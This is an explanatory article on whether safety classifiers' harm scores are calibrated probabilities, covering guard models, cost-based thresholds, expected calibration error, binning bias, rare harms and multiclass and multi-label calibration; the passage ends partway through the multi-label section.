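# Testing whether safety classifiers' probabilities are calibrated across many harm categories

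## Harm classifiers, their scores and the thresholds set on them

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text or an image is harmful. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms use them to check what users type and what the AI model writes back. For each kind of harm, such as hate, self-harm or violence, the classifier typically returns a category score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and software blocks any item whose score reaches it or sends the item to a human reviewer. The scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often items are actually harmful. For example, 20% of items with a score of 0.2 should be harmful.

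Many current safety classifiers are guard models, usually language models fine-tuned to judge prompts and responses. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta set the pattern with *Llama Guard*, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 10,500 labelled pairs of prompt and response. It takes in a conversation and a written list of forbidden categories, and outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates. Other developers have copied the design but use different categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that the main open guards' hazard taxonomies differ too much for a head-to-head comparison with its own models. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a guard with 29 fine-grained categories that flags a text when any category reaches its own threshold.

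### How a probability comes out of a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. To get a harm score, developers keep only the tokens that would answer the question. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), on a configurable guardrail platform, gives the usual formula, where z is a token's logit:

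p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If the logit is 3 for "unsafe" and 5 for "safe", the score is 0.12. Only the difference between the two logits matters. The formula ignores the probability the model gave to every other token, so a model that put 1% on "unsafe", 1% on "safe" and 98% on unrelated words would get a score of 0.5. When a label is several tokens long, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of its tokens and then divides by the total over all labels. This division makes the scores add up to one, but it does not ensure that they match how often each label is correct.

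Developers can get a score for each harm category by asking the model a separate question about each one. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses a yes-or-no question that includes the written policy for that harm, and applies the softmax to "Yes" and "No" to get the score. The overall score is the highest of the category scores.

A moderation service returns scores without showing how it computed them. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives example scores in 13 categories for a frame from a war film, including 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and 0.001 for harassment. The service flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence. OpenAI describes each score as the model's "confidence" that the category applies, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*,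 Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) excluded such services from their audit because they believed the scores could not simply be interpreted as probabilities.

Scores taken directly from token probabilities can vary with the wording of the prompt. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven general-purpose vision-language models the same safety question in 15 wordings. The unsafe probability for the same input varied with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. A score of 0.4 might well have been 0.2 or 0.6 with a different wording.

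Guards that write out an argument before giving the label have a different problem. The argument usually contains the conclusion, so the label token gets a probability close to 0 or 1 however doubtful the case was. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, saw this in moderation models at Meta. They sampled several arguments for each item and averaged the resulting probabilities, which moved some of the scores back toward the middle. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, so an operator could hardly tune a threshold on them.

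### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 items, 100 are harmful, so the base rate is 10%. Classifier A gives 100 items a score of 0.99, and 80 of those are harmful. It gives the other 900 a score of 0.01, and 20 of those are harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks the first group and passes the second, making 40 mistakes. Its accuracy, the share of items it gets right, is therefore 96%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it blocks, is 20 out of 900, or 2.2%. Its false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful items it passes, which is 20 out of 100, or 20%.

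Accuracy counts false alarms and missed harms together, so two classifiers with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. Gemma-2-9B had an accuracy of 83% and gpt-4.1-mini 85%, but Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%.

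Ranking measures need no threshold because they assess only whether harmful items get higher scores than harmless ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of blocked items that are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier blocks). Inan and colleagues used AUPRC to compare Llama Guard with its rivals. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score leaves them unchanged, even though a score of 0.2 becomes 0.04.

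Calibration measures how closely a classifier's scores match the observed frequency of harm. Classifier A is accurate but poorly calibrated, because its scores are overconfident. When it outputs 0.99, the frequency of harm is 0.80, and when it outputs 0.01, the frequency is 0.022, more than double the score.

Classifier B ignores its input and gives every item a score of 0.10. 10% of the items are harmful, so B is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because its AUROC is 0.5 and it blocks nothing at a threshold of 0.5. Its accuracy is still 90%, since the other 90% of the items are harmless.

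Classifier A's published counterpart is Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. It ranks unsafe examples very well by AUPRC, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found its probabilities much less reliable than those of the paper's own guard. Classifier B's counterpart is a constant that Weng and colleagues included as a reference. It gives every input a score of 0.403, the share of unsafe examples in their training data. On both of their benchmarks, the constant had a lower average expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) than the mean of the 15 wordings, whose AUROC was 0.73. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that a classifier can detect unsafe content, so a calibration figure has to be reported with a ranking measure.

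### What the threshold has to do with costs

Why would an operator who already has a good ranking care about the values? The standard answer comes from decision theory, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set it out for classifiers in general. Suppose that blocking a harmless item costs c_FP, that passing a harmful one costs c_FN, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the chance that an item is harmful. Blocking is a mistake only if the item is harmless, so it costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average. Passing costs p × c_FN on average. Blocking is at least as cheap when

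(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and solving for p gives the threshold, here in the form that Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use:

block when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The operator is then right to block many items that are probably harmless. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

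The p in this rule is the true chance of harm, but the operator has only the score. If the threshold is 0.05, an item with a score of 0.02 passes. If the true chance of harm for items like it is 0.10, passing it causes an average loss of 0.10 × 19 = 1.9, in units of one false alarm, while blocking it would have caused an average loss of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9. Each such item therefore adds 1.0 of avoidable loss, though its score was off by only 0.08. An error of the same size between 0.60 and 0.68 would have changed no decision, so with a low threshold, the small scores are the ones that need to be accurate.

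The base rate does not appear in the rule because a calibrated p already reflects it, but it does affect a moderator's average loss once the decisions are fixed. Hu computes this loss as (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the base rate and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With λ = 19, gpt-4.1-mini has the lower loss of the two models from Hu's benchmark when 5% of traffic is harmful (0.29 per item, against 0.33 for Gemma), but Gemma has the lower loss at 10% (0.39 against 0.52).

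In practice developers seldom start from costs. They try thresholds on labelled data and keep one that works. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), on guardrails for Bangla, refuses a prompt when the unsafe score is at least 0.43, and otherwise sends it to review if no class has a probability above 0.55. The developers picked both cuts on a development set of 348 examples. (Papers often call this "calibrating the threshold", which is a different thing from having calibrated scores.)

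*SIRF (2026)*, on a model for industrial content control, argues that deployment does not require calibration, because operators need a ranking they can cut at a high-precision point rather than absolute probabilities. The developers fit separate thresholds for each model and never reuse them for another. The argument has respectable theoretical support, since Ling and Sheng point out that searching labelled data for the threshold with the lowest misclassification cost requires only an accurate ranking.

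For one category, with plenty of labels and stable traffic, this seems right. It is harder to defend with 29 categories, because each needs enough labelled harmful items to set its own threshold. If the weight given to each kind of error changes, tuned thresholds also have to be searched for again, whereas calibrated scores would need only a division to find the new threshold. A tuned threshold also depends on the data used to tune it. Weng and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless inputs on one benchmark, but the same thresholds flagged 16% to 17% on another. Pipelines that calibrated the scores first did not fix this, flagging 17% to 20% on the second benchmark. Both approaches rely on labelled data that resemble the traffic.

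### Two ways to repair scores

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. For the label i among the possible labels j,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 pulls the probabilities toward each other, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. Developers choose T on held-out labelled data by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is the average negative log of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. Hu fitted a separate temperature for each of six general-purpose models. The values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, a sign that the models were heavily overconfident, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

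With two labels, temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, so ranking measures do not change. Hu adds that it leaves the decisions unchanged, which is true at a threshold of 0.5, because scaling never moves a score across 0.5, but not at 0.05. A temperature of 1.77 raises a score of 0.02 to 0.10, so the item from the cost example, which used to pass, is now blocked. Keeping the threshold at 0.05 after scaling has the same effect as lowering it to about 0.005 on the original scores.

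A single temperature cannot fully correct Classifier A, because lowering 0.99 to 0.80 takes a temperature of 3.3 and raising 0.01 to 0.022 takes 1.2. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the labelled items by score and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the observed labels. Wherever a higher-scoring group is harmful less often than the group just below it, the method merges the two and gives them their combined frequency of harm. On Classifier A it would map 0.99 to 0.80 and 0.01 to 0.022. However, it needs more data than temperature scaling, since each step is estimated only from the items within it, and merged items can no longer be told apart by score.

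### Null hypotheses and p-values

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will show some mismatch on a finite sample. Researchers use statistical tests to judge whether a mismatch is larger than chance would explain. A calibration test starts from the null hypothesis, a claim that the data might contradict, that the scores are calibrated. The p-value is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the one in the data if the scores are calibrated. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, a cutoff unrelated to the threshold of 0.05 above.

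Suppose that 100 items have a score of 0.2 and reviewers find 30 of them harmful. If each item's true chance of being harmful were 0.2, reviewers would find 30 or more about 1.1% of the time. The p-value, counting only excesses, is therefore 0.011, and the claim of calibration looks doubtful. A p-value is not the probability that the classifier is calibrated, or the score of any item. *OpenGuardrails* describes each blocking decision as a hypothesis test with "content is safe" as the null hypothesis, but the number it compares with the threshold is the softmax score, not a p-value.

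Now suppose there are only 10 such items and 3 are harmful. The frequency is again 30%, but the p-value is 0.32, which is too high to reject the hypothesis that the scores are calibrated. A large p-value can mean that the scores are good or that the sample is small. For rare harms the sample is often very small. Of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues labelled for Llama Guard, 89 concerned suicide and self-harm. They set aside a quarter of the data for evaluation, and a random quarter would contain about 22 of those prompts.

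## Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A p-value measures how surprising a mismatch is, but an operator also needs to know how large it is and at which scores it occurs. A reliability diagram shows both. To draw one, an analyst sorts items labelled by reviewers into bins by score. Each bin becomes one point, with its average score on the horizontal axis and the share of its items that are harmful on the vertical axis. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. A point above the diagonal means harm is more common than the scores imply, and a point below it means harm is rarer.

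Here are the bins for a hypothetical self-harm category with 1,000 labelled items:

| Scores | Items | Average score | Harmful items | Frequency of harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 800 | 0.04 | 56 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 100 | 0.35 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 60 | 0.65 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The lowest scores are too low and the rest are too high, so this classifier is overconfident at both ends, like Classifier A.

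Some analysts plot each point at the middle of its bin, but Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends using the bin's average score. The midpoint of the first bin is 0.125, and a point at (0.125, 0.07) would fall below the diagonal, so the classifier would seem to overstate the probability of harm in a bin where it understates it. The points also differ in precision, with a standard error for the frequency of about 0.009 in the first bin and 0.07 in the last, which has only 40 items.

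### From the diagram to one number

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the items:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |y_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, N is the total, y_b is the frequency of harm in the bin and s_b is its average score. For the self-harm category,

ECE = 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.15 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.046

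The same sum can be expressed in items. The scores in the first bin add up to 32, so the classifier predicted 32 harmful items there. Reviewers found 56, so the error is 24 items. The other bins are off by 5, 9 and 8, which brings the total to 46 items in 1,000. More than half of that total comes from the first bin, even though its gap is the smallest, because it has most of the items.

This figure estimates the true ECE, which *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines as the average of |E[Y | Z] − Z|. Here Z is the score, Y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and E[Y | Z] is the frequency of harmful items among those with exactly that score. When scores are continuous, there may be only one item at each value, so analysts use bins to approximate this frequency.

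Weather forecasters used most of these ideas long before machine learning researchers did. Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in 1950. Murphy and Winkler (1977) compared forecasters' stated chances of rain with how often it rained, and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) worked out the theory of comparing forecasters by their calibration. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015) introduced the name "expected calibration error". In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) object that the binned figure is not a mathematical expectation and prefer to read the E as "estimated".

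Expected calibration error (ECE) became popular after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which included reliability diagrams of an overconfident image classifier and found that temperature scaling brought its points closest to the diagonal. Lane, whose review covers 82 calibration metrics, counts about ten new ones a year since then. The usual choice is still ECE with 15 equal-width bins.

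### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average of (score − label)², where the label is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and lower is better. It mixes two qualities, which Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, separate like this:

Brier score = E[(r − s)²] + E[r(1 − r)]

Here s is an item's score, r is the true frequency of harm among items with that score, and E is the average over items. The (r − s)² term is the squared calibration error. The r(1 − r) term, called refinement, is small when the scores divide the items into groups that are nearly all harmful or nearly all harmless.

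The two parts of the Brier score can favor different classifiers. In the earlier example, Classifier A is overconfident but has a much better (lower) Brier score than Classifier B, which is calibrated but useless. A's score is 0.039, of which 0.004 is calibration error and 0.036 is refinement (the parts are rounded). B's score is 0.090, all of it refinement.

The Brier score is even less informative for a rare harm. If 0.5% of items are harmful, a program that always outputs 0 gets a Brier score of 0.005, which looks very good. Lane notes that the square root of the Brier score is an upper limit on the calibration error, but here that limit is 0.07, fourteen times the base rate.

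An analyst also can't compute the calibration part of the Brier score directly. If every item has a different score, each item is its own group, so r equals the item's label and r(1 − r) is zero. The whole Brier score then counts as calibration error. Splitting the Brier score therefore requires an estimate of r, which is also what bins are meant to provide for ECE.

### How the bins change the answer

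For the same classifier and data, the self-harm category has an ECE of 0.046 with four bins, 0.036 with two bins split at 0.5, and 0.002 with a single bin. The single-bin ECE is so low because the scores add up to 142, close to the 144 harmful items that reviewers found.

ECE shrinks because opposite errors inside a bin cancel. Suppose a bin has 100 items scored 0.02, of which 8 are harmful, and 100 items scored 0.18, of which 12 are harmful. The average score is 0.10, and so is the frequency of harm (20 out of 200). The bin adds nothing to ECE, yet every score in it is off by 0.06. With the earlier threshold of 0.05, the operator passes the items scored 0.02, though all of them should have been blocked because their true chance of being harmful is 0.08.

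Binning can hide a large calibration error. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that for any fixed set of bins and any classifier with continuous scores, there is some distribution of data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also prove that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the error. In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they estimated a recalibrated classifier's error at about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

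With hundreds of bins, each bin would have very few items, and a small bin can be well off the diagonal by chance alone. If 10 items have a perfectly calibrated score of 0.2, the frequency of harm among them will differ from 0.2 by 0.097 on average. With 1,000 items, the average difference is 0.010. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's difference, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a positive ECE.

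Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, derive the size of this bias for the squared version of ECE. For a perfectly calibrated classifier whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the estimate averages about K / (6n), where K is the number of equal-width bins and n is the number of items. With 15 bins and 200 items, that is 0.0125. Taking the square root gives a typical gap of 0.11 between score and frequency. With 2,000 items, the typical gap falls to 0.035. Someone who compares two guard models on test sets of different sizes could easily mistake this change in bias for a difference between the guards.

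Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. They also found that detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 items, and that with fewer than 500 items, only errors above 10 points were detected reliably. The roughly 22 self-harm prompts in Llama Guard's evaluation data would be far too few.

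Reliability diagrams are also sensitive to the number of bins. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams differ drastically.

The problem is not always this severe. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies programs that label the regions of an image, recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. ECE hardly changed for most methods, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But segmentation programs make a prediction for every pixel, which provides far more data than a moderation team usually has for one harm.

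More data alone does not guarantee an accurate estimate, though. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that applies to every estimator of squared ECE, with or without bins. If the scores cover some interval around a value c, some distribution of data makes the estimator's average wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2. For c = 0.5, that is 0.125, however large the sample. Any useful estimate therefore depends on assuming that the frequency of harm does not vary wildly between neighbouring scores. That assumption seems safe for most classifiers, but nobody can confirm it from the sample.

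### A tiny change can make the true error large

Even an analyst who knew the true ECE exactly would have a problem with it. Take Classifier B again, with its score of 0.10 for all 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful. Its true ECE is 0. Now raise the score of each harmful item to 0.101 and lower the score of each harmless one to 0.099. Every item with a score of 0.101 is harmful, so the gap there is 0.899. No item with a score of 0.099 is harmful, so the gap there is 0.099. The true ECE is now

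0.10 × 0.899 + 0.90 × 0.099 = 0.179

No score moved by more than 0.001, and the change improved the classifier, which now separates harmful from harmless items perfectly. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the extreme case, in which one harmless and one harmful item both have a score of 0.5, and moving the two scores slightly apart raises the ECE from 0 to almost 0.5.

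Whether binned ECE shows the jump depends on where the bin edges fall. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.1, which separates the two groups in the altered Classifier B and gives an ECE of 0.179. With four bins, all the items fall in the same bin and the ECE is 0.0008. In Gopalan and Hu's example, the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

The ECE of 0.179 is correct in one sense, because every item scored 0.101 is harmful, and anyone who reads that score as a 10% chance of harm is making a large mistake. But rounding the scores to two decimals would make the classifier perfectly calibrated again, so an operator cannot tell from a large ECE alone whether the scores need serious repair or just rounding. Another family of metrics avoids the jump by measuring how far the scores are from the nearest calibrated ones, which here is at most 0.001.

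### Rare harms

In most harm categories nearly all items are harmless and nearly all scores are close to zero. Suppose that a category has 10,000 labelled items. The classifier gives 9,800 of them a score of 0.001, and 98 of those are harmful, so the true frequency is 0.01, ten times the score. It gives the other 200 a score of 0.60, and 120 of those are harmful, which is exactly right. The ECE is

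0.98 × 0.009 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.009

The classifier's probabilities imply about 10 harmful items in the low group, but there are 98, which is 45% of all the harmful items in the sample. The ECE is still only 0.009, which most readers would take for excellent calibration. Lane lists this among the faults of ECE and gives the same pair of numbers as an example, noting that a stated probability of 0.001 against an observed rate of 0.01 barely raises the score.

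The cost can be large. If a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.005. All 9,800 items pass when the operator should have blocked them, and each adds 1.0 of avoidable loss, in units of one false alarm. (Whether anyone would really want to block 98% of traffic is another question, but sending it to a second, more expensive classifier might make sense.)

A different classifier could get the same ECE with the opposite fault. Suppose its low scores are accurate, but only 32 of the 200 items with a score of 0.60 are harmful. The gap there is 0.44, and 0.02 × 0.44 is again about 0.009. Its operator would get many false alarms instead of the many misses the first classifier would produce.

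Medical classifiers face a similar imbalance. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that assign several conditions to each patient. Calibration error was substantially higher for positive cases than for negative ones, whatever the number of bins. The paper also warns that adding bins makes the estimates noisier, particularly for rare conditions.

Some of the variants in Lane's review address imbalance, but they do not suit this problem well. One leaves out all probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01, so that the many tiny values do not dominate the average. In the first example above, that would discard all 9,800 items where the error is. Another gives more relative weight to bins with few items, which here would shift weight to the 200 items whose scores are already right. The review also includes a simpler measure, the ratio of expected to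 observed positives. For the low group it is 9.8 / 98, or 0.1, far below the value of 1 expected under good calibration. A moderation team could report this ratio for each bin next to the ECE, along with the counts.

Pooling can also hide errors. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a paper on a screening model, computes calibration separately for each held-out group of images and then averages the results, because pooling groups with different disease rates lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. Pooling moderation data from several languages or products would cause the same problem.

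### Better estimators

The simplest remedy is to choose bin edges that put the same number of items in every bin. The oral cancer study does this to avoid empty bins at high scores. Roelofs and colleagues simulated data with the same score distributions as ten real image classifiers and found that these equal-mass bins had consistently less bias than equal-width ones.

Zhou and colleagues found the reverse. For one classifier of small photographs, estimates of squared calibration error were off by an average of 0.002 with 15 equal-width bins and 0.31 with 15 bins that adapt to the scores. They suggest that the scores cluster at the extremes, which makes the adaptive bins very narrow there and coarse in between. The two groups measured different things, however. Roelofs and colleagues used only the probability of the predicted class, while Zhou and colleagues took each class's score separately,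 which is closer to how a harm category is scored.

Repeated scores may also contribute, since Dimitriadis and colleagues identify ties at the bin edges as the usual reason equal-mass bins are unstable. Guards produce many ties; the reasoning guard, for example, has 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. In the example with 10,000 items, ten equal-mass bins would also group the 200 high scores with 800 low ones.

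Dimitriadis and colleagues set the bins with isotonic regression. Each flat step of the fitted function becomes a bin, so users don't have to choose the number of bins. They measure miscalibration as the Brier score of the original scores minus the Brier score of the fitted ones, and draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated classifier's curve might stray by chance. The method assumes that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. This is reasonable for most classifiers, but the diagram cannot reveal a range of scores where the assumption fails.

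Debiased estimators keep the bins and subtract the part of the gap that chance would produce. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a version that treats the observed frequency in each bin as the centre of a normal distribution whose width depends on the number of items, draws new frequencies from it many times, and recomputes the gap. The added noise makes the new gaps larger on average, and the increase estimates how much noise had already inflated the original gap. Roelofs and colleagues found this kind of estimator best for models with nearly perfect calibration. Their own method, which keeps adding equal-mass bins for as long as the frequencies rise from each bin to the next, did better on realistic models. Choosing among three recalibration methods by its estimates gave the best one for 7 of 10 models, against 3 of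 10 for standard ECE.

Chatterjee and Barber measure calibration error without bins. They sort the items by score, compute label minus score for each, multiply each difference by the next item's, and average the products. If the classifier is calibrated, the positive and negative products balance out. If neighbouring items' scores err in the same direction, the average is positive. The expected value of this average never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it falls well short only if the error changes direction very often along the scale.

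Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a correction to the scores on part of the data and measure how much it helps on the rest. No correction can help a calibrated classifier, so the improvement is, on average, a lower bound on the true error. They compared 17 estimators on the predictions of 176 real two-class models, with new labels drawn from known probabilities. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same items overestimated the ordinary absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. Still, plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in accuracy. Plain ECE may be good enough for a single category with a few thousand labelled items, as long as users remember that it tends to overestimate the error.

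Kernel density estimators replace bins with a weighted average. To estimate the frequency of harm at a score of 0.20, the method averages the labels of all the other items, giving a label at 0.21 much more weight than one at 0.60. The weights come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two predictions are, and its bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A large bandwidth blurs real differences between scores. With a very small one, each estimate depends on one or two neighbours, so it jumps between 0 and 1 and the calibration error looks very large.

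Analysts have often chosen the bandwidth by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that best describes where the scores lie. Zhou and colleagues explain that this method ignores the labels and favours curves with a sharp peak at every observed score, so it tends to pick bandwidths that are far too small. They instead split the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part. For each candidate bandwidth, they estimate both parts for every item and add them, then keep the bandwidth whose sums best match the items' actual squared errors. Noise in the estimated frequency raises the calibration part and lowers the refinement part by the same amount, so it cancels out in the sum.

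On the classifier of small photographs, this reduced the average error of the estimate from 0.012 to 0.0007, though equal-width bins remained slightly better for some other models. The comparison on real data is also somewhat biased towards the new method, because the true calibration error was unknown and Zhou and colleagues used their own estimator, run on a larger pool of data, in its place. Their simulations avoid this bias because the truth was known, and the method also beat its rivals there when each class was judged separately. It became less competitive when it had to estimate the frequencies for the whole set of class probabilities at once, and it did worse as the number of classes grew.

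## What calibration means with many harm categories

Expected calibration error compares one score with one label. Most guards return several scores, and "calibrated" can then mean different things. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of calibration for classifiers that must choose one answer from a list, where the differences are easiest to see.

### Three levels of calibration

Suppose a guard classifies each text as exactly one of "safe", "hate" or "self-harm", and gives these classes probabilities s_1, s_2 and s_3 that add up to 1. Let Y be the correct class.

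Top-label calibration concerns only the class with the highest probability, written ŷ:

P(Y = ŷ | s_ŷ = p) = p

Among all texts whose highest class probability is 0.7, the guard has to be right 70% of the time, no matter which class got the 0.7.

Class-wise calibration takes each class c by itself:

P(Y = c | s_c = p) = p

For a classifier to be calibrated, 10% of the texts it gives a self-harm probability of 0.1 must be about self-harm, and the share must match the probability in the same way for every other class and value.

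Strong calibration uses all the probabilities at once:

P(Y = c | s_1, s_2, s_3) = s_c

Among texts with the exact prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 70% have to be safe, 20% hate and 10% self-harm.

Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, use the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to show what top-label calibration leaves out. It guarantees that predictions with a highest probability of 0.4 are right 40% of the time in the long run, but not that the other two probabilities are calibrated. Their main example is a classifier that grades tumours from 1 to 4. The predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) have the same top label, but the second gives grades 3 and 4 a combined probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, which could change the treatment.

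Lane likewise notes that full calibration could matter where the right action depends on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, as it often does in content moderation. For example, an operator who acts on any text with a self-harm probability above 0.05 will act on many texts whose top label is "safe". Top-label calibration doesn't cover the self-harm probabilities of those texts.

### How they come apart

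*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives a simple case in which top-label calibration holds but class-wise calibration fails. A classifier always predicts probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for three classes, while the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The 0.4 is correct, but the other two probabilities are each off by 0.2, and the class the classifier picks is not the most common one.

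For a classifier that passes both of these checks and still fails strong calibration, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, use six equally common predictions. Each row below is one prediction, with the true frequency of each class in brackets after its predicted probability:

| First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
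| 0.1 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.6 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |

The first class gets a probability of 0.6 in the last two rows, where its true frequencies are 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6. The errors cancel in the same way for every class and every probability value, and the top label is right 60% of the time overall. But no row's probabilities all match the true frequencies. In the fifth row, for example, the second class has a probability of 0.1 but never occurs.

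Strong calibration implies both class-wise and top-label calibration, but class-wise calibration does not guarantee top-label calibration. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of 40 items on which each class is calibrated separately, but the 20 predictions with a top probability of 0.4 are right only 35% of the time. Class-wise calibration pools every item on which the first class gets 0.4, including those on which another class gets 0.6. Top-label calibration leaves the latter out of its 0.4 group.

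With only two classes, class-wise and strong calibration are the same, since one probability fixes the other. Top-label calibration is still weaker, as Resin and colleagues say, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues both call it equivalent. Suppose a guard gives 100 texts an unsafe score of 0.9, and 80 of them are harmful. It gives another 100 texts an unsafe score of 0.1, and none of them is harmful. Its top label has a probability of 0.9 every time and is correct for 180 of the 200 texts, or 90%. The guard is perfectly calibrated by the top-label standard, although both of its unsafe scores are 0.1 too high. An ECE computed from the top label's probability can therefore miss errors that matter to anyone who sets a threshold on the unsafe score.

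Papers use different names for these properties. Resin and colleagues call strong calibration "auto-calibration", and other authors call it canonical, multiclass or distribution calibration. Some papers use "marginal calibration" for class-wise calibration, but Resin and colleagues use it only for a much weaker property, that the average predicted probability of each class equals its base rate. A claim that a guard is "marginally calibrated" could therefore refer to either property.

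### Harms that overlap

Harm categories are rarely mutually exclusive. A threat against a religious group can be hate, harassment and violence at once. Hive's *Text Moderation*, a guide from a company that sells moderation models, explains that separate parts of its model score categories such as hate and violence independently, and that one message can meet several definitions. The task is therefore multi-label, and the scores need not add up to 1. In the sample response in OpenAI's *Create moderation*, the scores for a text with an image add up to 3.5. If those scores are calibrated, items like it fall into 3.5 categories on average.

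For multi-label classifiers, let Y_c be 1 if category c applies and 0 if it does not. Top-label calibration has no direct counterpart because the classifier does not choose a single class. Class-wise calibration becomes

P(Y_c = 1 | s_c = p) = p

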